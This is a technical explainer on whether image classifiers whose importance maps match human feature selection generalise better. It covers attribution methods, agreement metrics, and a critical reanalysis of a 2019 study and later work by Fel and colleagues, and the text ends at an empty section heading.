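# Does agreement between neural network and human feature selection predict better generalisation in image classifiers?

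## What does it mean for a network and a person to select the same features?

An image classifier is a program that labels what a photograph shows, such as "minivan" or "kimono". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Researchers can estimate which parts of a photograph a trained network relies on, and they can ask people to mark the parts that matter to them. This choice of image parts, by a network or a person, is called feature selection. (Statisticians use the same term for choosing input variables.) Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, compared three networks with crowd workers and concluded that networks closer to human selection tend to generalise better, meaning they do better on photographs absent from their training. Testing such a claim requires a map of what the network uses,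 a map of what people use, a way to compare the two, and a choice of new photographs on which to measure generalisation.

### The networks and the test

The usual benchmark for image classifiers is ImageNet, which grew to over 14 million hand-labelled images in more than 20,000 categories, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). Most research uses a subset of 1,000 categories from a yearly contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest, which began in 2010 and drew entrants from more than fifty institutions. The subset has about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withhold. For each image, a network produces 1,000 scores, one per category. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct category has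 the highest score. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which it has one of the five highest scores.

The networks in the 2019 study, VGG, Inception and ResNet, are convolutional networks that came out of this contest. The first layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter's grid of responses is a feature map, and later layers apply their own filters to the feature maps of earlier ones.

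In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built VGG almost entirely from 3×3 filters, the smallest size that can distinguish left from right and up from down. Their best versions have 16 to 19 layers, and the largest has 144 million weights.

Inception, described by Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) in *Going deeper with convolutions*, is built from modules that each run 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side on the same input and join the outputs. This lets the network handle patterns of several sizes at once. The contest entry had 22 layers but only a twelfth as many parameters as the 2012 winner. *Xception* (2016) lists the later versions as V2, V3 and a hybrid, Inception-ResNet.

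ResNet was designed to address a problem in which, past a certain depth, extra layers made ordinary networks worse even on their own training images. Kaiming He and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, added each block's input back to its output, $y = F(x) + x$, so that a block has to learn only a correction to its input. Without this change, their 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 28.5%, slightly worse than the 27.9% of an 18-layer one. With it, the 34-layer error fell to 25.0%, and the design worked at up to 152 layers. They call the added paths "shortcut connections", which are unrelated to the misleading visual cues also known as shortcuts. The network that Zhang and colleagues label "ResNet" is actually the hybrid Inception-ResNet-V2.

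### Computing a network's importance map

An importance map scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it matters to recognising that image. An attribution method computes such a map for a trained network. Common attribution methods include gradients, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which measure different quantities.

The gradient method starts from a case where the answer is obvious. Suppose the score for category $c$ were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$. Then the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but in the close neighbourhood of one image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it well. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the weights of that local approximation, which are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

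$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{q}\,|w_{ij,q}|$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the importance of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and $q$ runs over the red, green and blue channels. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. A large value means a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The maps are detailed but, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), tend to be noisy.

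Sensitivity to a tiny change is one thing, and the amount a region contributed to the score is another. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, aims at contribution. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. For images, the payoff is the class score and the players are usually superpixels, small groups of adjacent, similar pixels. The value of superpixel $i$ is

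$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all $M$ superpixels and $f(S)$ is the network's expected score when only the superpixels in $S$ are visible. The square bracket is what superpixel $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction in front averages that addition over every order in which the superpixels could appear one at a time.

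Suppose an image has two superpixels, a face and some snow, and the score for "wolf" is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with only the face visible, 0.3 with only the snow visible and 0.9 with both visible. The face adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.6 if it is revealed second, so its value is the average, 0.5. The snow adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive scheme has values that always sum to the whole change, gives zero to absent features and never lowers a feature's value when its contribution grows. With 50 superpixels there are $2^{50}$ subsets, about a quadrillion, so in practice software estimates the values. Whoever runs the method must also choose what replaces a hidden superpixel, for instance the average of its neighbours.

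For a linear score, the gradient at pixel $i$ is the weight $w_i$, whatever the image. If the pixels are independent, the SHAP value is $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the weight times the pixel's difference from its average value. So a pixel with a large weight and exactly average brightness is very important on the gradient map but has zero importance on the SHAP map.

Grad-CAM moves from pixels to the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, where the responses correspond more closely to things like object parts. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute it in two steps:

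$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The first step takes the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to feature map $A^k$ and averages it over the map's $Z$ positions, which gives one weight per feature map. The second step adds up the feature maps using those weights and applies ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero, because negative regions probably belong to another category. For VGG, the result is a coarse 14×14 grid over a 224×224 image, so each cell covers a block of 16×16 pixels. But in a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights the cat and the map for "dog" highlights the dog, while pixel gradients for the two categories look nearly the same. Researchers still disagree about how far to trust any of these maps.

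### Collecting maps from people

Nobody can take the derivative of a person, so researchers ask people what matters, or watch their eyes.

The largest collections come from clicking games. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) uses two of them. In Clicktionary, one player marks the important parts of a photograph, and those parts appear on a blank canvas for a second player, who tries to recognise the object as quickly as possible. ClickMe has the same rules, except that the second player is a VGG network. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player clicked it. ClickMe covers 196,499 images and Clicktionary only 200, though Fel and colleagues consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable. ClickMe players were choosing parts for a neural network to recognise, and they might have picked somewhat different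 parts for another human.

Ranking image segments provides more information per person. Zhang and colleagues divided each image into 50 segments, called superpixels, and showed workers the image with its correct label. They asked the workers to click every segment that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. They then used a statistical model to combine the workers' rankings into one ranking per image.

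Gaze is the third source. An eye tracker records where a person's eyes come to rest on a photograph, and the density of those resting points serves as the map. This avoids introspection, but it is expensive and hard to scale, so Zhang and colleagues asked workers directly. Clicks and rankings capture what people report relying on, and Zhang and colleagues concede that people may use more context than they acknowledge. Gaze maps are also incomplete, since people take in a good deal from the edges of their vision.

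### Measuring agreement

Agreement is the measured similarity between a network's importance map and a human one. The choice of measure matters, as a toy example shows. A photograph of a husky in the snow next to a pine tree is divided into six segments, and a person and two networks have each ranked the segments from most important (1) to least (6).

| Segment | Person | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
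| Face | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ears | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Body | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Legs | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Snow | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Pine | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Precision at k, or p@k, is the share of the network's top k segments that people also selected. In this example, the person's selection is her first three segments. Network A's top three are face, snow and ears, and two are in her selection, so p@3 = 2/3 ≈ 0.67. Network B's top three are the same as hers in a different order, so p@3 = 1. A random ranking would average 0.5 here, because her selection contains half the segments.

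Kendall's tau compares the orderings themselves. It goes through every pair of segments and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs they put in opposite orders ($D$):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Six segments make 15 pairs. Network A orders four of them differently from the person. It ranks snow above ears, body and legs, and pine above legs, so τ = (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47. Network B reverses all three pairs within the person's top three and all three within the bottom three, so τ = (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20. Network B therefore agrees with the person more than A does by p@3, but less by τ.

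Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, with 0 meaning no relation. Zhang and colleagues use a weighted version in which the top of the ranking counts for more. This suits their data because workers click only some of the segments, and those nobody clicked go at the bottom in random order.

Spearman's rank correlation works from the gap $d_i$ between the two ranks of each segment:

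$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the toy example, the squared gaps add up to 16 for both networks, so each has ρ ≈ 0.54. Fel and colleagues compute this correlation over the pixels of each image, then divide it by a noise ceiling, which is how well people's maps agree with one another. To get the ceiling, they split the players at random into two halves, correlated the maps from the two halves, and averaged over a thousand such splits, which gave 0.66. Dividing by this ceiling turns a raw correlation of 0.54 into 0.54/0.66 ≈ 0.82. Without the division, the score would penalise a network for failing to match people where people themselves differ.

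All of these measures ignore where the segments are. If the person puts her whole weight on the face, then a network that puts everything on an ear is just as wrong by p@1 as one that puts everything on the pine. Earth mover's distance (EMD) corrects for that. It treats each map as a pile of sand with total weight 1, and asks for the least work that would turn one pile into the other:

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{t_{ij} \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} t_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

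Here $t_{ij}$ is the amount moved from segment $i$ to segment $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and the moves must use up the first pile exactly and complete the second. If the ear is one unit from the face and the pine is five units away, the distances are 1 and 5. A lower EMD means closer agreement, while for the other measures a higher value does.

### Which accuracy, and which claim?

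"Generalises better" can mean higher in-distribution accuracy or higher out-of-distribution accuracy. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new images from the same source as the training images, such as top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on images that differ systematically from the training images, such as corrupted photographs or objects against unusual backgrounds.

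Accuracy on new data from the same source and accuracy on data from a different source can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a text classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, then trained a second version after manually removing many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. On new posts from the same newsgroups, the original scored 94.0% and the cleaned version 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the original scored 57.3%, little better than chance, and the cleaned version 69.0%. The newsgroup data contains cues like the word "Posting", which appears in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

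The claim that agreement goes with better generalisation is also ambiguous. It could mean that, across many trained networks, those that agree more with humans tend to be more accurate. It could also mean that an architecture generalises better when trained with an added penalty for departing from human maps than when trained as usual. Neither claim implies the other. For example, better training recipes could raise both accuracy and agreement, a confound that would make the two correlate across models even if increasing agreement alone had no effect on accuracy. The two relationships can even have opposite signs, as they do in the results of Fel and colleagues.

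### Why expect a link at all?

Intuitively, agreement should predict generalisation because low agreement can reveal shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. People know a lot about wolves before they see any training set, so they would not choose the snow as the important part of a wolf photograph. A network that relies on the snow would therefore show low agreement with people, a sign that it may misclassify wolves without snow.

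Ribeiro and colleagues built this classifier. They hand-picked 20 training images so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then fitted logistic regression to features from an early layer of a ready-made Inception network. On 60 further images, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

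At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as a feature it might be using. The students then saw the same ten images with importance maps from LIME, the paper's own attribution method. LIME greys out random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the score. After seeing the maps, only 3 students trusted the model, and 25 mentioned the snow.

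This is thin evidence for a link across networks, because the experiment used only one classifier, which was designed to be bad, and measured the students' trust. But it does show that a mismatch between a network's map and human expectations can expose a real flaw that a score of eight out of ten would hide. In a companion experiment with the newsgroup classifier, crowd workers with no machine learning background looked at the words that mattered most to the classifier and deleted the ones that seemed irrelevant. Accuracy on the web pages improved, even though the workers never saw those pages. So human judgement about features can carry information about performance on other data, at least in text and for a dataset as flawed as this one.

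### Why doubt it?

A map shows where the important regions are, but little about how the network uses them. Two networks could both rely entirely on the husky's face, one responding to the shape of the muzzle and the other to the texture of the fur. They would agree with people equally well but might differ in accuracy on a blurred photograph. Some cues also have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", whose predictions no map of superpixels can explain.

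The more serious objection is that context which people ignore can still be predictive in the test set. In one of the photographs from Zhang and colleagues, people marked only the kimono, while the networks also picked out the faces and hands of the women wearing it. Fel and colleagues found more broadly that people select less context than networks and concentrate on object parts. If most kimono photographs in the training set include a face, most of those in the validation set will too, because both sets come from the same source. A network that gives the face some weight therefore becomes more accurate but agrees less with people. Not all context is a shortcut, either, since a driver in the seat is decent evidence for a go-kart in nearly any photograph, even if people don't click on the driver.

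The newsgroup results give a rough estimate of this trade-off. Removing the features that a person would reject lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on posts from the same source and raised it by 11.7 points on the web pages. If the same holds for images, agreement should help most when the context changes between training and test, and could easily hurt when it doesn't. The 2019 claim is based on ImageNet accuracy, which is measured without a change of context.

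## Where does the claim come from, and what did VGG, Inception and ResNet show?

Zhang and colleagues ran their 2019 study in two stages. In the first, crowd workers ranked the parts of 300 photographs by importance, and the researchers compared those rankings with importance maps from three networks. In the second, other workers tried to guess the object as its parts appeared one at a time. The claim about generalisation comes from a first-stage table with one row per network. In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues write that "models that are close to human understanding also generalise better". They are more cautious in the results section, where they observe that ImageNet accuracy correlates with agreement and that this fits the arguments of two 2018 papers. Both the table and the two papers support the claim less strongly than they appear to.

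### The photographs and the human rankings

Zhang and colleagues used 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Three researchers at their university chose them from the list of names, without seeing any images. A category had to be familiar and have a single clear meaning, which ruled out "crane" (a bird or a machine). It also couldn't be a subtype of another category or have a subtype of its own, which ruled out "cat" and "Persian cat". Zhang and colleagues then drew six images at random from each category, keeping only images that all three networks classified correctly.

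The study divided each image into 50 superpixels, which tend to follow the object's outline. A plain grid would have been simpler, but a square cell can contain an important piece of the object together with a lot of background. Five workers ranked the segments of each image, which produced 1,500 rankings from 68 people in 17 countries, or about 22 images per person. The study paid $7.50 an hour, admitted only workers in the platform's most reliable tier, and mixed in test questions with known answers. The instructions explicitly encouraged workers to include context where it helped, so if they concentrated on the object, that was their own choice.

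Workers clicked different segments, and different numbers of them, so checking whether they agreed with one another required a measure that copes with incomplete lists. Zhang and colleagues used rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares the top segment of two lists, then the top two, then the top three, and so on:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-\beta)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}\beta^{\,d-1}A_d$$

Here $A_d$ is the share of the two workers' top $d$ segments that appear in both lists, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls with rank. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. The average over pairs of workers was 0.7, which Zhang and colleagues call high. That average can't serve as a noise ceiling for the networks, because they scored the networks with different measures.

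To merge the five rankings of an image into one, they fitted a Plackett-Luce model. The model gives every segment a positive weight $w$ and treats a worker's clicks as a series of draws. At each draw, a segment's chance of being next is its share of the weight that remains:

$$P(i_1, i_2, \dots, i_k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{w_{i_j}}{\sum_{l \notin \{i_1,\dots,i_{j-1}\}} w_l}$$

Suppose a photograph of a go-kart had only three segments: the chassis with weight 5, a wheel with weight 3 and the driver with weight 2. The chance of clicking the chassis first is 5/10, and the chance of clicking the wheel next is 3/5, so the ranking "chassis, wheel, driver" has probability 5/10 × 3/5 = 0.3. If a worker stops early, the product has fewer factors. The fitting procedure finds the weights that make all five workers' clicks most probable, and sorting the segments by weight gives the combined human ranking.

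### The scores

In the study, "VGG" means VGG19, "Inception" means Inception-V3, and "ResNet" means Inception-ResNet-V2, a hybrid closely related to Inception-V3. Different teams trained the three networks on the same 1.2 million ImageNet images, using different methods.

For each network, Zhang and colleagues used SHAP to score the same 50 superpixels that the workers had clicked, then sorted them by score. Using the same segments for both is a strength of the design, since it prevents a difference in map resolution from looking like disagreement between the network and people. The results below are split into easy and difficult images, according to how workers did in the guessing game.

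| Measure | Images | Inception | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p@5 | easy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| p@5 | difficult | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| p@10 | easy | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| p@10 | difficult | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| τ (weighted) | easy | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| τ (weighted) | difficult | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| EMD (lower is closer) | easy | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| EMD (lower is closer) | difficult | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
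| ImageNet top-1 accuracy, % | all | 80 | 79 | 72 |

On an easy image, people had also selected about 4.5 of Inception's five most important segments, compared with about 2.2 of VGG's. Inception and ResNet were nearly identical on every measure, and VGG was far behind.

Part of the gap between the τ of 0.31 and the p@5 of 0.89 is an artefact of random ordering in the human ranking. People selected about 18 of the 50 segments in each easy image, and the other 32 are at the bottom of the ranking in random order. The order is therefore random for 496 of the 1,225 pairs of segments in an image, so even a network that matched the human ranking as closely as possible would average an ordinary τ of only about 0.60. The study used a weighted τ, which gives less weight to the bottom of the list, so the maximum average is higher but still below 1.

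Zhang and colleagues report that the three networks differ significantly on every agreement measure (p < .001). They used one-way analyses of variance, which test whether the differences between the networks' averages are larger than image-to-image variation would produce. With 300 images, this is a solid result about agreement, but it doesn't bear on accuracy. Each network has only one accuracy figure, so the sample size for the relationship between agreement and accuracy is three. Using several agreement measures doesn't enlarge that sample, because they all compare the same pairs of rankings, and Zhang and colleagues note that they correlate with one another.

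### Two sets of accuracies

The accuracies in the table conflict with others in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues give top-1 accuracies of 78.8% for Inception, 82.2% for ResNet and 74.5% for VGG when they describe the networks. ResNet is 3.4 points ahead of Inception in that description but a point behind it in the table.

The table's figures probably come from an older documentation page, Keras' *Applications*, from a software library that distributes ready-trained networks. Zhang and colleagues give the exact number of parameters in each network (143,667,240 for VGG, for example) and a depth of 572 layers for ResNet, all of which match that page. It lists top-1 accuracies of 78.8% for Inception-V3, 80.4% for Inception-ResNet-V2 and 72.7% for VGG19. The first two round to 79 and 80, which are the table's top two figures but in the opposite rows, so someone probably swapped them. Later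 versions of the documentation revise the numbers slightly but keep the order. Keras' *应用 Applications*, the Chinese edition, lists 80.3% for Inception-ResNet-V2 and 77.9% for Inception-V3.

The match with the Keras figures makes a copying error more plausible than a real difference in ranking. A real difference is still possible, because Zhang and colleagues attribute the table's accuracies to the official ImageNet test set, while the Keras figures are for the validation set, and two networks this close could rank differently on the two sets.

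If only the accuracies were swapped, the network that agrees most with people is not the most accurate one. If whole rows were swapped, so that the agreement scores labelled "Inception" belong to ResNet, the rankings by agreement and by accuracy match. We can't tell from the published numbers which happened, but it matters less than it might seem because the two networks differ by only 0.02 in p@5.

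### What can three points support?

The usual measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line is the Pearson correlation, $r$, which runs from −1 to 1. Taking p@5 on easy images and the table's accuracies, each network's deviation from the average is 0.16, 0.14 and −0.30 for agreement and 3, 2 and −5 for accuracy, in the order Inception, ResNet, VGG. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{(0.16)(3) + (0.14)(2) + (-0.30)(-5)}{\sqrt{0.1352 \times 38}} = \frac{2.26}{2.27} \approx 0.997$$

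where 0.1352 and 38 are the sums of the squared deviations. This is almost a perfect line. With the accuracies from the model descriptions, the same calculation gives 0.88.

Both numbers sound impressive, but high correlations are cheap with three points. The three deviations in each set always sum to zero, so each set amounts to an arrow in a flat plane, and $r$ is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. If agreement and accuracy were unrelated and every direction were equally likely, the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as $r$, positive or negative, would be

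$$P = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos|r|$$

| Source of the accuracies | Inception | ResNet | VGG | $r$ with p@5 | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results table | 80 | 79 | 72 | 0.997 | 5% |
| Model descriptions | 78.8 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 0.88 | 31% |
| Older Keras page | 78.8 | 80.4 | 72.7 | 0.97 | 15% |

With the accuracies from the model descriptions, a correlation this strong would appear by chance nearly a third of the time if the quantities were unrelated. Even the correlation of 0.997 is only just significant at the conventional 5% level, and it depends on the figures that are probably wrong.

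With VGG lowest in both agreement and accuracy, $r$ also can't fall below about 0.47, whatever the exact accuracies are. The whole result depends on VGG. Without it, only two points remain, and a line through two points always fits exactly, so the correlation is +1 with the table's accuracies and −1 with those from the model descriptions.

The data support a much narrower claim, that two related networks from the Inception family are more accurate than VGG and their feature selections are closer to people's. VGG differs from the other two in age, structure and size (it has six times as many parameters as Inception), and any of these differences could explain the gap in accuracy or the gap in agreement with people.

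### VGG is close to chance

VGG's p@5 of 0.43 is only slightly better than a random ranking would score, so it is weak evidence that VGG relies on the same segments as people. If people selected 18 of the 50 segments, five segments picked at random would include 1.8 of theirs on average, a precision of 0.36. VGG's five include 2.15 on average. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect precision is 1, Inception scores about 0.83, ResNet about 0.80 and VGG about 0.11.

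The figure of 18 is approximate. It is the average Zhang and colleagues report for people on easy images. They report nearly the same average for every network, counting a segment as selected when its SHAP score is positive. It isn't clear whether the human figure counts one worker's clicks or all five workers' clicks together. If precision were computed from a set of 21 or 22 segments, VGG would be exactly at chance.

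The other scores suggest the same. VGG's τ is 0.01 on easy images and 0.00 on difficult ones, which is what a random order would produce, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as negative in the text. Inception's p@5 of 0.89 and p@10 of 0.77 imply that people selected 89% of its first five segments and 65% of its next five. For VGG, the figures are 43% and 47%. If a ranking reflects what people find important, agreement should fall further down the list, as it does for Inception but not for VGG.

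Yet VGG classified all 300 of these images correctly, so it must be using something in them. It may rely mostly on parts that people ignore. Or SHAP may produce a poor map for VGG in particular, in which case the low score reflects the attribution method and is little evidence about the network. That would invalidate the correlation, because its direction depends entirely on VGG.

### Only correct answers

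Zhang and colleagues kept only images that all three networks classified correctly, so each network's accuracy on the study's own images is 100%, and agreement can't be compared with differences in accuracy there. They had to use accuracy figures from outside the study. Those figures cover all 1,000 ImageNet categories, including the many dog breeds and other fine distinctions that the selection rules excluded, while the agreement scores cover 50 everyday categories. A network could lead on ImageNet because it is better at telling terriers apart, yet be no better on categories like "kimono" and "go-kart".

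There is good reason to compare only the images that a network classified correctly. When a network mistakes a husky for a wolf, a map of its evidence for "wolf" isn't comparable with a map of what people use to recognise a husky. The filter also means that VGG's low agreement can't be a by-product of its making more mistakes. But it removes the cases in which a network got the answer wrong because it relied on the wrong part of the image, and the argument from shortcuts is about those cases.

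The same method could have supported a stronger test. For a single network, one could compare agreement on images it classifies correctly with agreement on images it gets wrong, using the network's map for the correct label both times. This would provide hundreds of observations per network instead of one, while holding the architecture, training and attribution method fixed. A positive result would show that agreement and accuracy go together within a network, but not that agreement causes accuracy, since a blurry or cluttered photograph might lower both. As related future work, Zhang and colleagues suggest looking at cases where a person and a network make the same error.

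### What the two cited papers measured

A correlation across three networks would carry more weight if it confirmed an established finding, and Zhang and colleagues present theirs that way. They credit two earlier papers with arguing that models which correlate more with human feature selection tend to generalise better, but neither paper measured feature selection.

The first is about video games. In *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning*, Doumas, Puebla and Martin (2018) trained a model called DORA to play Breakout, in which a paddle moves left and right and bounces a ball into blocks. They then tested it on Pong, in which the paddle moves up and down and has to get the ball past an opponent. A simple visual program first turned each screen into a list of objects with positions, sizes and colours. During 250 games of random moves, DORA compared pairs of objects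 and learned relations such as "further right than" and "higher than". It then learned by trial and error which moves worked in which arrangements, such as moving right when the ball was further right than the paddle. In Pong, DORA matched left-right movement in Breakout to up-down movement, and so inferred that it should move up when the ball was higher than the paddle.

Doumas and colleagues compared DORA with four neural networks and two people who were new to both games. All the systems played Breakout about as well as the people or better. On Pong, DORA played well from its first game, as a person did, while the networks did poorly. The researchers measured performance by game score throughout. They did not compute importance maps, ask people which parts of the screen mattered, or classify photographs.

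The experiment even points away from feature selection as the explanation. Three of the four networks received the same list of objects as DORA, produced by the same visual program, and still failed at Pong. Unlike them, DORA represented relations between objects in a way that carried over to a new game. That is a hypothesis about how a system stores information, and two systems could attend to the same parts of an image but store the information in completely different forms. Later work in this line also used games. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) describes a follow-up by Doumas, Puebla, Martin and Hummel in which DORA learned relations from a dataset of pictures, but it was again tested on whether it could use them to play Breakout and then Pong.

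The second paper, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), is closer to the subject. It compared people with VGG-19, GoogLeNet (the original Inception) and ResNet-152 on photographs degraded in twelve ways, including noise, blur, reduced contrast and rotation. These networks are similar to those in the 2019 study, though only VGG-19 appears in both.

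They took care to make the comparison fair. People don't naturally sort dogs into a hundred breeds, so the researchers grouped ImageNet's categories into 16 broad ones such as "dog", "car" and "chair". A network's answer was the broad category whose fine categories had the highest total probability. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that limits further processing in the brain, and then clicked one of the 16 categories. Most experiments had five or six participants, and there were 82,880 trials in total.

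The researchers recorded accuracy at each level of degradation and the entropy of the answers, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of answers that named category $c$. Entropy is 4 bits when all 16 categories are used equally often and 0 when the answer is always the same. People and networks performed similarly on greyscale and false-colour images. People did better on all the other distortions, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for strong noise, blur and rotation. As the images got worse, people kept spreading their answers over the categories, while the networks gave mostly the same few answers. With strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time.

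Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on the degraded images. Each network then beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but the training rarely helped with other distortions. Networks trained on every distortion except one type of noise scored only 11 to 14% on that noise. Chance is about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scores over 70%.

These results establish that people generalise better than those networks to many kinds of unfamiliar image, but not that a network which worked more like a person would generalise better too. The paper contains no measure of where people or networks looked for evidence. It also compares people with three networks, and doesn't test whether the more human-like networks in a group are also the more robust ones. The entropy scores compare only which answers people and networks gave, and two systems can share a bias towards "bottle" while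 relying on different parts of the picture. The superhuman results also complicate the inference, because those networks surpassed people on a familiar distortion after being trained on it, without any human maps.

Geirhos and colleagues come closest to discussing feature selection when they remark, citing separate work, that making networks rely more on shape looks like a promising way to make them robust to noise. But shape is a kind of cue, and an importance map records only location.

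## Does the pattern hold across many more architectures?

In 2022, Fel and colleagues compared 84 trained networks with human feature-importance maps from ClickMe and Clicktionary. The most accurate networks matched the human maps less closely than some older, weaker ones did. In a 2025 follow-up with hundreds of networks, agreement rose with ImageNet accuracy up to a point and then fell. The 2019 claim may therefore hold for weaker networks, but it fails for the strongest ones, at least when generalisation means in-distribution accuracy.

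### How the clicking games produce a map

In both games, the second player has to recognise the object as quickly as possible from the parts that the first player clicks, so the first player has a reason to start with the parts that best identify it.

The map for a photograph combines the clicks of many players. If eight players out of ten click on a hare's eye and two click on the grass beside it, the eye gets a value of 0.8 and the grass 0.2. The ClickMe maps concentrate on the front of an object. For animals this is usually parts of the face, and for tools it is the working end, such as the blade of a shovel.

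The second player in ClickMe is a VGG16 network, so people who notice which parts it recognises may start choosing those parts. That would raise the measured agreement of VGG and similar networks with humans. Both players in Clicktionary are human, so a result that appears with both sets of maps is unlikely to be caused by the VGG16 partner.

### The 84 networks

The 2022 comparison included 50 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet and 6 trained on extra data. It also included 10 vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch influence every other, and 6 networks that learned partly from unlabelled images. The remaining 13 had training designed to make them robust to noise or to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to fool a network. (These numbers add up to 85, which is also the total on the project page.)

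Fel and colleagues used the gradient method for all the networks because it is quick and has no settings to adjust for each one. They scored agreement only on images from ImageNet's validation set, dividing the Spearman correlation by the noise ceiling of 0.66. The table gives the three networks whose scores they discuss in most detail, and its last column shows the correlation before that division. DenseNet121's accuracy comes from the Keras documentation.

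| Network | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Agreement, % of ceiling | Raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet33 | 63% | 22% | 0.15 |
| DenseNet121 | about 75% | 38% | 0.25 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.8% | 22% | 0.15 |

DenseNet121 had the highest agreement of all the networks with ordinary or robustness training, and ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy. ConvNeXt's accuracy is about 23 percentage points higher than BagNet33's, but the two networks' maps agree equally well with human feature selection.

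All of these scores are low. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than a fixed map, the average of all the ClickMe maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture.

Fel and colleagues call the relationship a trade-off, and in their plots they shade the Pareto frontier, the boundary formed by the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and agreement. A Pareto frontier can't slope upwards, because it excludes any network that is less accurate and agrees less with people than another network does. Its downward slope alone is therefore not evidence of a trade-off. But if the 2019 claim held perfectly, one network would lead on both measures and the frontier would be a single point. Instead, the most accurate network has little more than half of DenseNet121's agreement. That is good evidence against agreement rising steadily with accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about the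 average network than about the best ones.

The pattern doesn't depend much on the game or the resolution of the maps. Fel and colleagues found a similar trade-off with the Clicktionary maps, and again after shrinking the ClickMe maps by factors of 4 and 16. Networks that scored well on one game's maps also tended to score well on the other's, with a correlation of 0.77. So the VGG16 partner in ClickMe probably didn't cause the result.

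Fel and colleagues suggest two reasons why agreement might fall as accuracy improves. The best networks may have surpassed people on ImageNet, in which case copying people would limit their accuracy. Or the networks may have improved partly by using shortcuts in ImageNet, which would raise their scores on its validation images without making them better at recognising objects elsewhere. They consider shortcuts at least as likely, because many ImageNet labels are wrong or ambiguous, which makes "superhuman" accuracy hard to interpret. ImageNet accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right.

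### Where VGG, Inception and ResNet fall

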